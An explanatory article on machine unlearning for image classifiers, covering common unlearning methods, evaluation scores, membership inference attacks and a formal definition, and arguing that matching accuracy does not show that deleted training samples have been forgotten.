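# Why machine unlearning can keep accuracy high and still leave forgotten samples recognisable as training data

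## What does machine unlearning promise, and how is it usually scored?

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training samples from a trained machine-learning model. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Researchers took up the problem largely because of privacy law. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), known as the "right to be forgotten", lets people demand on certain grounds that a company erase their personal data "without undue delay". Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists withdrawn consent and unlawful processing among those grounds.

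Deleting a person's data from a database is simple, but removing its influence from a trained model is harder. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that erasing the raw records achieves little if a model has already absorbed their patterns, which may include sensitive details. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) likewise held in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data does not always count as anonymous. The law firm CMS, in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, notes that if a developer broke the law in building a model, regulators might order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or to retrain the model.

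A 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used a realistic scenario in which a developer trains a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then ask for their data to be deleted. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly 1,200 teams entered. The surest way to meet such a request is to delete the photographs and retrain the network from scratch. This takes under an hour for a small image classifier. But training GPT-4 cost over $100 million, according to an estimate cited in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), so retraining a model of that size for every deletion request is impractical.

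The forget set is the training samples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Unseen samples come from the same source, but the developer never trained on them. The original model is trained on the forget and retain sets together, and an unlearning method alters it to produce the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It serves as the reference for perfect unlearning because the forget set never influenced it.

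Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining, up to the randomness of training. Full retraining does this trivially. Another method, which Hayes and colleagues credit to Bourtoule and colleagues, splits the training data into shards, trains one model per shard, and combines the models' predictions. On a deletion request, only the model whose shard held the sample is retrained. This saves a lot of work when requests are few, but the saving disappears if the deleted samples are scattered over most shards, and models trained on small shards may be less accurate to begin with. Approximate unlearning (some papers say "inexact") changes the original model with little computation but doesn't guarantee that the result matches a retrained one. Almost everything that follows concerns approximate methods.

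### How the common methods work

Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Approximate unlearning methods mostly use the same kind of adjustments, starting from the original model's weights.

Fine-tuning is the simplest unlearning method. The developer trains the original model for a few more passes on only the retain set, hoping that it will forget the samples left out. Neural networks do lose some of what they learned earlier when they train on other data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

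Gradient ascent reverses training by taking steps that raise the loss on the forget set. It does nothing to protect the rest of the model, so researchers added fine-tuning on the retain set. GA+ fine-tunes after gradient ascent, while NegGrad+ does both at once, with a parameter that sets the balance.

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCRUB, which keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and trains a second copy, the "student". Training pushes the student's output probabilities away from the teacher's on the forget set, while keeping them close and lowering the ordinary loss on the retain set. This can drive the forget-set error too high, so a variant called SCRUB+R saves the model after every pass and then rewinds to the version whose forget-set error is closest to the error on comparable held-out samples.

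Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed ℓ1-sparse unlearning in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*. The method fine-tunes the model on the retain set with an added penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes unimportant weights towards zero. They chose this penalty because they had derived a bound for gradient ascent under which the distance to the retrained model shrinks as more of the weights are zero.

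Random relabelling gives every sample in the forget set a random label and trains the model on these false pairs. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a mask. It computes how strongly each weight affects the loss on the forget set, lets only the more influential half of the weights change, and trains on the retain set at the same time to limit the damage.

These older methods remain the standard baselines. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), for example, compares gradient ascent, fine-tuning, random relabelling and SalUn.

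### The usual scores

Jia and colleagues set out five scores that many later papers adopted: accuracy on the forget set (which they report as error, or one minus accuracy), accuracy on the retain set, accuracy on test data, the result of a simple membership inference attack, and running time. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given sample was in its training data.

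The figures below come from Fan and colleagues, who removed a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images from a ResNet-18, a standard image network. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The figures are averages over ten trials, and the attack column gives the share of forget-set pictures that the attack classed as not training data.

| Model | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Attack: "not training data" (%) | Minutes |
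|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.76 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 43.29 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.37 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 2.70 | 2.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.31 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 1.70 | 0.13 |
| Random relabelling | 92.39 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 2.64 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 95.81 | 97.74 | 91.59 | 9.84 | 2.36 |
| SalUn | 97.15 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 2.66 |

A shorter running time is better, and the NeurIPS competition cut methods off at about a fifth of the retraining time. In every other column, the target is the number in the first row. Jia and colleagues state explicitly that a higher forget-set error is not in itself better.

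Ideal forget-set accuracy is close to test accuracy, not zero. A network that never saw a particular photograph of a horse has seen many other horses, so it will usually classify this one correctly too. The retrained model classifies 94.76% of the forget set correctly, within about half a point of its accuracy on test images, because it never trained on either set. A model that did well on test images but failed on the deleted ones would reveal which images had been deleted.

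Zero accuracy on the forget set is the right target when that set is an entire class. The retrained model then has no examples of the class, and Jia and colleagues found that it got every deleted picture wrong. Kurmanji and colleagues note that a developer who wants to remove a harmful bias may want the highest possible error on the forget set, whatever a retrained model would do. Neither exception covers the ordinary deletion request, which removes a few people's data and keeps data from many similar people.

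The accuracy gap is the difference between the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set and the retrained model's. In the table, fine-tuning is 4.61 percentage points above the retrained model and SalUn is 2.39 above, while random relabelling is 2.37 below. Under-removal means the model still treats a forgotten sample more like training data than a retrained model would. Over-removal means the model does worse on the sample than a retrained model would, which also makes the sample recognisable. Either can occur even when the accuracy gap is small, because accuracy measures only whether the top label is right.

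The attack column makes sense only as a comparison with the first row, the retrained model. The attack learns to separate retain-set samples from test samples by the model's confidence, and the evaluator then applies it to the forget set. The retrained model never saw the forget set, so a flawless attack would label every sample "not training data" and score 100%. This one scores 12.88%, mistaking roughly seven in eight unseen pictures for training data, so it is close to useless as a detector. Compared with the retrained model, fine-tuning (2.70%) leaves the forget set looking too much like training data, and random relabelling (37.36%) makes it look too little like it.

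Papers often combine these columns into one score. Fan and colleagues average the four distances from the retrained model, which gives 1.15 points for SalUn and 3.78 for fine-tuning. Triantafillou and colleagues instead multiply a measure of forgetting quality by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's, once for the retain set and once for the test set. This lowers the score of a method that forgets by damaging the model. One advantage of multiplying over averaging is that a good result on the retain set cannot make up for a failure to forget.

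### Membership inference and its numbers

Membership inference works because networks tend to be more confident, and to have lower loss, on samples they trained on. The unlearning version can be described as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns the forget set, and flips a coin to decide whether to pick a forgotten sample or an unseen one. The attacker receives the sample and access to the unlearned model, and has to guess which kind of sample it is.

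A population attack applies one decision rule to all samples, such as "call it forgotten if the loss is below 0.2". A per-sample attack fits a separate rule to each sample. This typically requires shadow models, which the evaluator trains on known data to learn how outputs differ between members and non-members.

Attack accuracy is the share of correct answers over equal numbers of forgotten and unseen samples. Random guessing gives 50%, and so should any attack on a perfectly unlearned model. Kurmanji and colleagues ran a simple population attack based on losses after deleting part of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. The attack reached 65% against the original model and 78% against SCRUB, so the deleted pictures had become easier to identify than before unlearning. This would be expected if their error had risen too far. Rewinding lowered the figure to 59%. The attack reached 54% against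 the retrained model, even though that model had never seen the deleted pictures, so with three runs per method, a difference of a few points deserves little weight.

Attack accuracy treats all samples alike, so it can hide the fact that some forgotten samples are easy to recognise. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 forgotten and 1,000 unseen samples, and the attack gives each a score, with higher scores meaning "more likely forgotten". The evaluator sets the threshold so that only 10 unseen samples (1%) score above it. Suppose 100 forgotten samples also score above it, and that scores below the threshold are noise.

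The attack then classifies 100 forgotten and 990 unseen samples correctly, an accuracy of 54.5% on the 2,000 samples. A second common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly drawn forgotten sample scores higher than a randomly drawn unseen one, and here it is about 0.545. Both scores make the attack look harmless because they are close to chance, which is 50% for accuracy and 0.5 for AUC. But 100 of the 110 samples that the attack flagged really were forgotten, so the attacker can be about 91% certain that anyone on that list was in the forgotten set.

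TPR at 1% FPR detects this. It is the share of forgotten samples that an attack identifies (the true positive rate) when it wrongly flags 1% of unseen ones (the false positive rate). In the example it is 10%, ten times what guessing would give. Privacy is promised to each person separately, so the attack's failure on most samples does little for the people in the exposed 10%. This measure is therefore usually the one to look at first when a paper reports it.

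### A formal definition

Each attack tests for particular weaknesses, but a definition of successful unlearning has to cover all of them. According to Kurmanji and colleagues, Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 and required the model to give the same outputs as if it had never been trained on the deleted example. In 2019 Ginart and colleagues relaxed this to similar outputs, borrowing from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for how much any one person's data may affect a result.

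Triantafillou and colleagues use a definition in this tradition. It compares distributions of models, because training involves chance: run the same procedure twice with different random seeds and the weights come out slightly different. In words, an unlearning method succeeds if every kind of model is almost exactly as likely to come out of unlearning as out of retraining. Write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training algorithm and $U$ for the unlearning method. Then $U$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

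$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

and

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Let $R$ be "models that are more than 99% confident about Anna's photograph", and suppose that 20% of retraining runs produce such a model. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, between about 18% and 22% of unlearning runs may produce one. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the range is about 3% to 89%, which is a very weak guarantee. Exact unlearning is the case where both numbers are zero.

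Theory generally doesn't provide $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for the approximate methods above, so evaluators have to estimate them from the behaviour of many trained models.

Kurmanji and colleagues relay two objections to using retraining as the standard. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no sample in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so matching a retrained model's weights does not prove that a model has unlearned anything. Goel and colleagues argued that matching those weights isn't necessary either, since retraining with other settings would have produced different ones. Both objections seriously weaken the case for measuring the distance between one unlearned model and one retrained model. They are less of a problem for the definition above, which judges a procedure over many runs. The second still applies in part, because someone has to choose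 the training settings that define the reference.

### Two questions that papers often merge

Unlearning can be judged by whether an outsider with access to the unlearned model can tell forgotten samples from unseen ones, or by whether anyone can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) call the first privacy leakage and the second efficacy, and define a separate game for each.

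If an unlearned model is indistinguishable from a retrained one, then forgotten samples are no easier to spot in it than in the retrained model, which never trained on them. But forgotten samples can also look like unseen ones in a model that differs from a retrained one. For example, a method might make the network a little less confident about every picture, forgotten or not. Forgotten and unseen pictures could then look alike, while the confidence values would show that the model was not a retrained one. Naderloui and colleagues found a similar effect in practice, with unlearned and retrained models diverging even on samples that neither had trained on.

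The paper by Hayes and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. Its introduction describes an attacker who must decide whether a model was retrained or unlearned. In its formal game, the attacker sees only the unlearned model and must decide whether a sample was forgotten or unseen. The attack built for that game uses retrained models to estimate the outputs on unseen samples, which is safe only if unlearning leaves those outputs unchanged.

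Whether privacy leakage or efficacy matters depends on who is asking. A person whose photograph has been deleted has to worry about privacy leakage to strangers who can only query the final model. A developer who wants to tell a regulator that a three-minute procedure achieved the same result as retraining needs evidence of efficacy, and a failed attempt to identify the deleted photographs does not provide it.

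## Why do accuracy scores miss what the model still remembers?

An unlearned model can match a retrained one's accuracy on the retain, test and forget sets and still respond differently to deleted samples than to unseen ones. Accuracy-based measures don't capture this difference, but *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes them as the most widely used, and *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses the absolute accuracy gap as its primary unlearning score.

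### A model that nobody changed

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on 50,000 pictures and then has to delete 500 of them. The original model correctly classifies every training picture and 90% of test pictures. A model retrained on the remaining 49,500 pictures would also get all of those right. It would get about 90% on both the test set and the 500 deleted pictures (the forget set), because it trained on neither.

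Suppose the developer does nothing and presents the original model as the unlearned one. Its retain accuracy is 100% and its test accuracy is 90%, the same as the retrained model's. Neither figure includes the forget set. Computing accuracy over all 50,000 pictures would hardly help, since the retrained model's 50 errors on the deleted pictures lower its score only to 99.9%.

Hayes and colleagues list three goals for an unlearning method: it should take less computation than retraining, produce a model similar to a retrained one, and keep test accuracy close to the original model's. Leaving the original model untouched meets the first and third goals, so only the comparison with a retrained model can show that nothing was removed. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) accordingly treat prediction accuracy as a measure of usefulness and the removal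 of data as a separate quantity that is much harder to measure.

Forget-set accuracy does catch this developer, because it is 100% where the retrained model has 90%. The same difference gives an outsider a very simple attack, which is to guess "forgotten" whenever the model labels a picture correctly and "unseen" whenever it doesn't. On 500 forgotten and 500 unseen pictures, the guess is correct for all the forgotten ones and for the 50 unseen ones that the model gets wrong. That makes 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack and give its accuracy as

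$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

In the unlearning version, accuracy on the forget set takes the place of training accuracy.

The gap attack scores only 55% on a model that has forgotten nothing, because the model also labels 450 of the 500 unseen pictures correctly. The attack cannot distinguish those pictures from the ones the model was meant to forget.

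### Matching the accuracy without forgetting

Suppose the developer now lowers forget-set accuracy to 90%. The gap attack is then correct on 450 forgotten and 50 unseen pictures, so it is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. All three accuracies match the retrained model's.

A developer could get this result by adding a rule that returns a wrong label for 50 of the deleted pictures and leaving the model otherwise untouched. The model would still produce exactly the same outputs for the other 450 as it did before the deletion. No serious method works like this, but the example shows that reaching the right accuracy doesn't prove the model has forgotten the pictures.

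Real methods can have a subtler version of the problem, because accuracy ignores confidence. Here is an invented set of results in which the accuracies match and the confidence values don't:

| Model's output | Forgotten pictures (of 500) | Unseen pictures (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, confidence above 99% | 400 | 200 |
| Right label, lower confidence | 50 | 250 |
| Wrong label | 50 | 50 |

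Accuracy is 90% in both columns, but an attacker who guesses "forgotten" whenever the model gives the right label with more than 99% confidence is correct on 400 forgotten and 300 unseen pictures, or 70% overall. This example shows under-removal, but over-removal could be just as easy to detect. If an unlearning method left most of the deleted pictures with the right label but unusually low confidence, the attacker could guess "forgotten" for correctly labelled pictures with low confidence instead.

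Hiding a model's confidence values doesn't necessarily hide which samples it trained on. Choquette-Choo and colleagues attacked models that return only a label by testing them on slightly rotated or shifted copies of a picture, or by searching for the smallest change that would flip the label. A network's label tends to stay correct under larger changes if the network trained on the picture. The search for the smallest change did at least as well as an attack that used confidence values, and both beat the gap attack. These were ordinary trained models, most of them heavily overfitted (much better on their training data than on new data), so the experiments didn't measure how much of this signal a given unlearning method leaves behind.

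There is some evidence, though, that attacks can get most of their information from whether the model's answers are right or wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) measured how far the accuracy of various attacks rose above 50%. The gap attack's margin was 92.8% of the best attack's on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and 74.9% on another dataset, Texas-100. *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020) built a simple attack that is provably optimal for someone who knows only a model's training accuracy, its test accuracy and the proportion of data used for training. It was often about as accurate as more elaborate attacks from 2017.

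If that correlation held for unlearned models, closing the accuracy gap would remove most of the leak. But the models in these experiments had not been through unlearning. Overfitting raised both their accuracy and their confidence on training data, so the accuracy difference was a decent proxy for the confidence difference. An unlearning method tuned to hit a target accuracy on the forget set defeats the gap attack by design, but confidence need not change to match, so the correlation is least reliable where a developer would want to use it.

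### Errors that cancel out

Averaging accuracy over samples can also hide differences on individual samples. Suppose Anna's photograph is hard to classify, so only 80% of retrained models get it right, while all of them get Ben's right. Among unlearned models, all get Anna's right and 80% get Ben's right. Average accuracy over the two photographs is 90% for both groups, so the accuracy gap is zero, even though the unlearned models score 20 percentage points too high on Anna's photograph and 20 points too low on Ben's.

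Hayes and colleagues found that several unlearning methods made some forgotten samples harder to recognise as training data and others easier. In the NeurIPS competition, Triantafillou and colleagues found that the faces hardest to unlearn were largely different for the two entries with the best overall forgetting scores.

### Why a small gap guarantees nothing

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define an attack's advantage as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Against the unchanged model, the gap attack flags 100% of forgotten pictures and 90% of unseen ones, an advantage of 10 percentage points. The confidence attack, applied to the table above, flags 80% and 40%, an advantage of 40 percentage points.

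Write $P$ for the distribution of the model's outputs on forgotten samples and $Q$ for the distribution on unseen samples, where an output includes whether the label was right. A population attack that looks at one output per sample comes down to choosing a set $A$ of outputs that trigger the guess "forgotten". Its true positive rate is $P(A)$ and its false positive rate is $Q(A)$, so

$$\text{advantage} = P(A) - Q(A) \le \sup_{B}\,|P(B) - Q(B)| = \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

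The quantity on the right is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. The best possible attack of this kind reaches this value.

"The label is right" is one such event. Call it $C$. Then

$$|\text{acc}_{\text{forget}} - \text{acc}_{\text{unseen}}| = |P(C) - Q(C)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

The difference in accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on the leak but no upper bound. If the difference is 10 points, some attack has an advantage of at least 10 points. If the difference is zero, the inequality implies only that the best advantage is at least zero, which is true of every model. For the three rows of the table, the total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the columns, or $\tfrac{1}{2}(40 + 40 + 0) = 40$ points. Finer confidence bands could raise that figure but couldn't lower it.

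The accuracy gap concerns efficacy, but the same inequality applies to it if $Q$ stands for the retrained model's outputs on the forget set. An evaluator who can use a separate rule for each sample can do better. The limit is then the average of the distances for the individual samples, so Anna's 20 points and Ben's 20 points no longer cancel.

Yeom and colleagues proved that, in an extreme case, the true distance can be large while accuracy looks fine, even outside invented tables. They altered a training algorithm so that it uses secret keys to turn each training picture into several random-looking companions with random-looking labels, then trains the model on these as well. Anyone who holds the keys can compute a picture's companions and check whether the model returns the expected labels. With ten possible labels and three keys, a picture from outside the training data would pass by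 luck about once in a thousand tries. Ordinary pictures don't resemble the companions, so the model's performance on ordinary pictures barely changes. Yeom and colleagues tested the method on convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, and could identify which pictures were in the training data with very little loss of accuracy.

The training was deliberately sabotaged, so this result doesn't indicate how much methods without such sabotage leak. It does show that close accuracies can't prove the leak is small without a further assumption about how the developer trained the model.

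Attacks share this weakness to a lesser degree. In *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023) proved that a divergence between distributions, related to the distance above, governs the accuracy of the best possible membership attack. They warn that another attack may succeed where one has failed. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise states that its attacks cannot certify that no leak remains. Still, an attack that uses confidence can test more events than just "the label is right", so it can give a higher lower bound on the leak.

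### The accuracy gap in the NeurIPS competition

Triantafillou and colleagues compared the accuracy gap with their forgetting score, which reflects how well tests on the model's confidence can tell unlearned models from retrained ones on each face. They used a ResNet-18 that sorted faces into ten age groups. The forget set was about 2% of the training data and included every picture of each person in it.

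Fine-tuning left forget-set accuracy at 93.6%, against 85.6% for retraining, a gap of 8.0 points. It also had the lowest forgetting score, so both measures showed a failure. (The paper calls this gap the "lowest" while also calling it a poor result. Since smaller gaps are better, only "poor" fits the numbers.)

Several other methods had similar accuracy gaps but very different forgetting scores, and Triantafillou and colleagues concluded that the gap is not a good proxy for unlearning under the formal definition. Retain and test accuracy were no better as proxies. SCRUB, for example, scored high on both but low on forgetting. The entry with the best forgetting score, Sebastian, reset 99% of the weights in the network's main layers before fine-tuning, which lowered its accuracy.

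The forgetting score and the accuracy gap were bound to disagree somewhat, because only the forgetting score takes confidence into account. The comparison also covers only one dataset and one type of network. A low forgetting score shows that unlearning worked poorly, but it doesn't prove that the model leaks private information.

The competition's figures also show how a developer with no retrained model for comparison could misjudge how much a model has forgotten. The original model's test accuracy was 96.43%. A developer who took that as the target for the forget set would have concluded from fine-tuning's 93.6% that the model had forgotten slightly too much, when it was 8 points more accurate on that set than a retrained model. The test set was probably a poor guide because the forget set contained only two of the ten age groups, and mostly one of them. Tu and colleagues avoid such mismatches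 by splitting the data at random and averaging an attack's results over all possible splits, so that every sample is equally likely to be forgotten or unseen. They proved that every attack then has an advantage of exactly zero against retraining.

### What accuracy is still good for

Accuracy measures whether the model still classifies pictures correctly, which privacy tests can't do. A network that gave the same probabilities for every picture would defeat every attack on its outputs, but it would be useless as a classifier.

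A large accuracy gap is also evidence of failure, because of the floor. How large the gap must be depends on the size of the forget set. With 500 pictures and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 500}$, or about 1.3 points. A difference of two or three points between two models could therefore be chance, but eight points would be hard to explain by chance.

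Accuracy also takes little compute to measure. Evaluators can calculate the gap from one unlearned and one retrained model, whereas the competition paper's main experiments used 1,024 of each for a single estimate of the forgetting score. It therefore makes sense to use the gap to rule out clear failures and run the more demanding tests only on the remaining methods. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 18 methods, used a similar sequence for its attacks. It reported the three accuracies separately from the attack results, and ran a compute-heavy per-sample attack only on methods that had already withstood a lighter population attack.

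Triantafillou and colleagues allow that the accuracy gap might be enough for some purposes. A plausible case is a company removing outdated pictures to keep its model current. If nobody minds whether a stranger can work out which pictures it removed, the company mainly needs to know whether the model still gives the right answers.

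## How do unlearning methods leave a trace?

A retrained model has a particular loss on each forgotten sample, but a developer can't learn that loss without the retraining they want to avoid. Approximate methods therefore optimise substitute targets, such as a low loss on the retain set or a high loss on the forget set. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "missing targets" problem.

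A short formula gives a rough idea of how far such a method moves any one sample. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $L_x$ its loss on sample $x$. If a training step changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, then

$$\Delta L_x \approx \nabla L_x \cdot \Delta\theta.$$

The gradient $\nabla L_x$ points in the direction of weight change that raises the loss on $x$ fastest. An unlearning step raises the loss if it points partly in that direction, lowers it if it points the other way, and hardly changes it if the two are at right angles. The method's objective determines the step, so different objectives tend to leave different traces.

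| Mechanism | Typical method | What an attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the objective acts on forgotten samples | Fine-tuning | Loss and confidence like those of training data |
| The objective raises forget-set loss without limit | Gradient ascent, SCRUB | Loss above that of unseen samples |
| False labels replace the true ones | Random relabelling | Unusually low confidence |
| Samples change at different speeds but share one stopping point | SCRUB+R | Some losses too low, others too high |
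| Steps on one forgotten sample also move others | Gradient ascent with a separate stopping level per sample | Losses that rise past the retrained level |

### Fine-tuning puts no pressure on the forget set

Fine-tuning lowers $L_R$, the average loss on the retain set, and its objective doesn't include the forget set. Each step is $\Delta\theta = -\eta\nabla L_R$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The original model already fits the retain set almost perfectly, so $\nabla L_R$ is close to zero and the weights barely move.

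Suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The retained sample has inputs (1, 0) and the correct answer 1, while the forgotten sample has inputs (1, 1) and the correct answer 2. Training on both gives $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, which gets both right. Training from zero weights on the retained sample alone gives $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the retrained model predicts 1 for the forgotten sample. If the developer instead fine-tunes the original model on the retained sample, the error is already zero, so the weights don't change and the model still predicts 2 for the forgotten sample.

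*Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) reaches the same result for linear regression with more weights than samples, where the fine-tuned model's loss on the forget set stays at zero, unlike the retrained model's. The argument for deep networks is less formal. Georgiev and colleagues point out that if a loss function has a single lowest point, descending on the retain set leads to the retrained model. But a deep network can fit the retain set with many sets of weights, and fine-tuning starts from one of them, so little drives it away.

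The ℓ1-sparse method also trains only on the retain set, but its penalty pushes weights toward zero even where the retain loss is flat. In the two-weight example it would shrink $w_2$ to zero, because fitting the retained sample doesn't require it. Weights in a real network usually serve many samples, so the effect is less clear-cut. It may still help explain why ℓ1-sparse came much closer than plain fine-tuning to the retrained model's forget-set accuracy in Fan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results.

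Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, measured an extreme case of under-removal. They tried to make a small image network forget 100 training pictures from one class, first using CIFAR-10 and then using celebrity faces. Models retrained without those pictures misclassified 19.3% of them for CIFAR-10 and 15.3% for the faces. The fine-tuned models, like the original models, misclassified none in either case, even though the fine-tuning used a slightly large learning rate to encourage forgetting.

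### Raising the loss has no natural end

Gradient ascent does act on the forget set, by maximising a loss that usually has no upper bound. The standard classification loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so it goes to infinity as $p$ approaches zero. But a model retrained without the forget set has an ordinary, often low, loss on most forgotten samples.

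The loss also rises unevenly. Its slope with respect to the correct label's raw score is $p - 1$, which has a size of 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. The rest of the network affects the size of each step too, but ascent tends to start slowly on a sample the model has learned well and speed up as the model's confidence falls. A developer who stops early therefore gets under-removal, but may get over-removal by waiting only a little longer. In the experiments of Golatkar and colleagues, gradient ascent stopped too early, since it also left a 0% error on both sets of 100 deleted pictures.

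*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) examines whether small disturbances around the original model's minimum grow or die out during this starting phase. Unlearning succeeds if the forgetting updates diverge from that minimum and fails if they stay near it. On this account, stronger memorisation can make forgetting easier. However, a model can leave the original minimum and still end up far from where retraining would have led.

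SCRUB has the same open end. Its objective, which Kurmanji and colleagues minimise over the student's weights, is

$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{retain}} d(x) + \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{retain}} \ell(x) - \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{forget}} d(x).$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the sizes of the retain and forget sets, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. The quantity $d(x)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's output probabilities, which is zero when the two outputs agree and has no upper limit. Because of the minus sign, the objective keeps improving as the student moves away from the teacher on the forget set, even after it is further from the teacher than the retrained model is.

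Random relabelling trains the model to be too uncertain about the forgotten samples. If the method draws a fresh random label from ten classes each time it trains on a picture, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives every class a probability of 10%. A retrained model would usually be far more confident about an ordinary picture. Golatkar and colleagues measured the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. After random relabelling, the entropies of the forgotten samples clustered around the level expected by chance, whereas those of the retrained model did not. They called this the "Streisand effect", which is when an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

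SalUn's training on the retain set ought to limit the damage. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked this in *FaLW* by comparing the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to a forgotten sample's true label. If the unlearned model's probability is higher by more than a small tolerance, the paper calls this under-forgetting (under-removal), and if it is lower by more than that, over-forgetting (over-removal). When they used SalUn to remove a random fifth of CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-18, the unlearned model's probabilities were consistently below the retrained model's.

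That is over-removal, but in Fan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, SalUn was more accurate on the forget set than the retrained model, which looks like under-removal. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the datasets and the shares of deleted data differ. Both could even hold for a single model, if it still predicted most labels correctly but with less confidence.

### Forgotten samples resemble retained ones

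Gradient ascent on Anna's photograph changes weights that the model also uses for photographs of similar people. Methods such as NegGrad+ add gradient descent on the retain set to repair the damage, but this can lower the loss on Anna's photograph again.

In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tested gradient ascent, with and without descent on the retain set, on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each picture, they compared the margins of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. The margin measures how far the score for the correct label exceeds the scores for the others. Most settings either barely changed the models or badly damaged them.

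The outcome depended heavily on the forget set. With just ten random pictures, some gradient ascent runs came close to matching retraining without breaking the model. But they needed the right learning rate and stopping point, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues could identify them only because they had retrained models for comparison. With a forget set of highly influential pictures, no setting produced any sign of unlearning. On another set, some runs worked, using about a quarter of the computation of retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

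One possible explanation for the trace is the statistical dependence between forgotten and retained samples. For a forget set $F$ drawn at random, the retrained model's accuracy on $F$ differs from its test accuracy by $\epsilon$ or more with a probability of at most $2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$. If $F$ contains 500 pictures, the probability of a difference of ten percentage points or more is below 0.01%. A method that lowers forget-set accuracy to ten points below test accuracy is therefore almost certainly moving the model away from the retrained one.

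For logistic regression, a much simpler kind of classifier, they prove a stronger result: with correlated data and certain sizes of forget set, combining descent and ascent moves the model further from the retrained solution no matter when the developer stops, so leaving the model unchanged would be better. It remains a conjecture that the same mechanism causes the failures in deep networks. The experiments are consistent with it, but also with the simpler explanation that ascent has no target.

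### One stopping point cannot suit every sample

SCRUB+R addresses the open-ended objective by choosing when to stop. But it guides the rewinding with the error on held-out samples, which is a single number for the entire forget set.

Forgotten samples don't all reach the output levels of retrained models at the same time. Georgiev and colleagues followed individual CIFAR-10 pictures through a SCRUB run. For each picture, they fitted a bell curve to the outputs of retrained models, then tracked how likely the unlearned models' average output was under that curve. Many forgotten pictures matched the retrained models well and then overshot, each at a different time. Whenever the developer stops the run, some pictures haven't yet reached their retrained level and others have passed it. The study observed this directly, but the observation doesn't explain why some pictures move faster than others.

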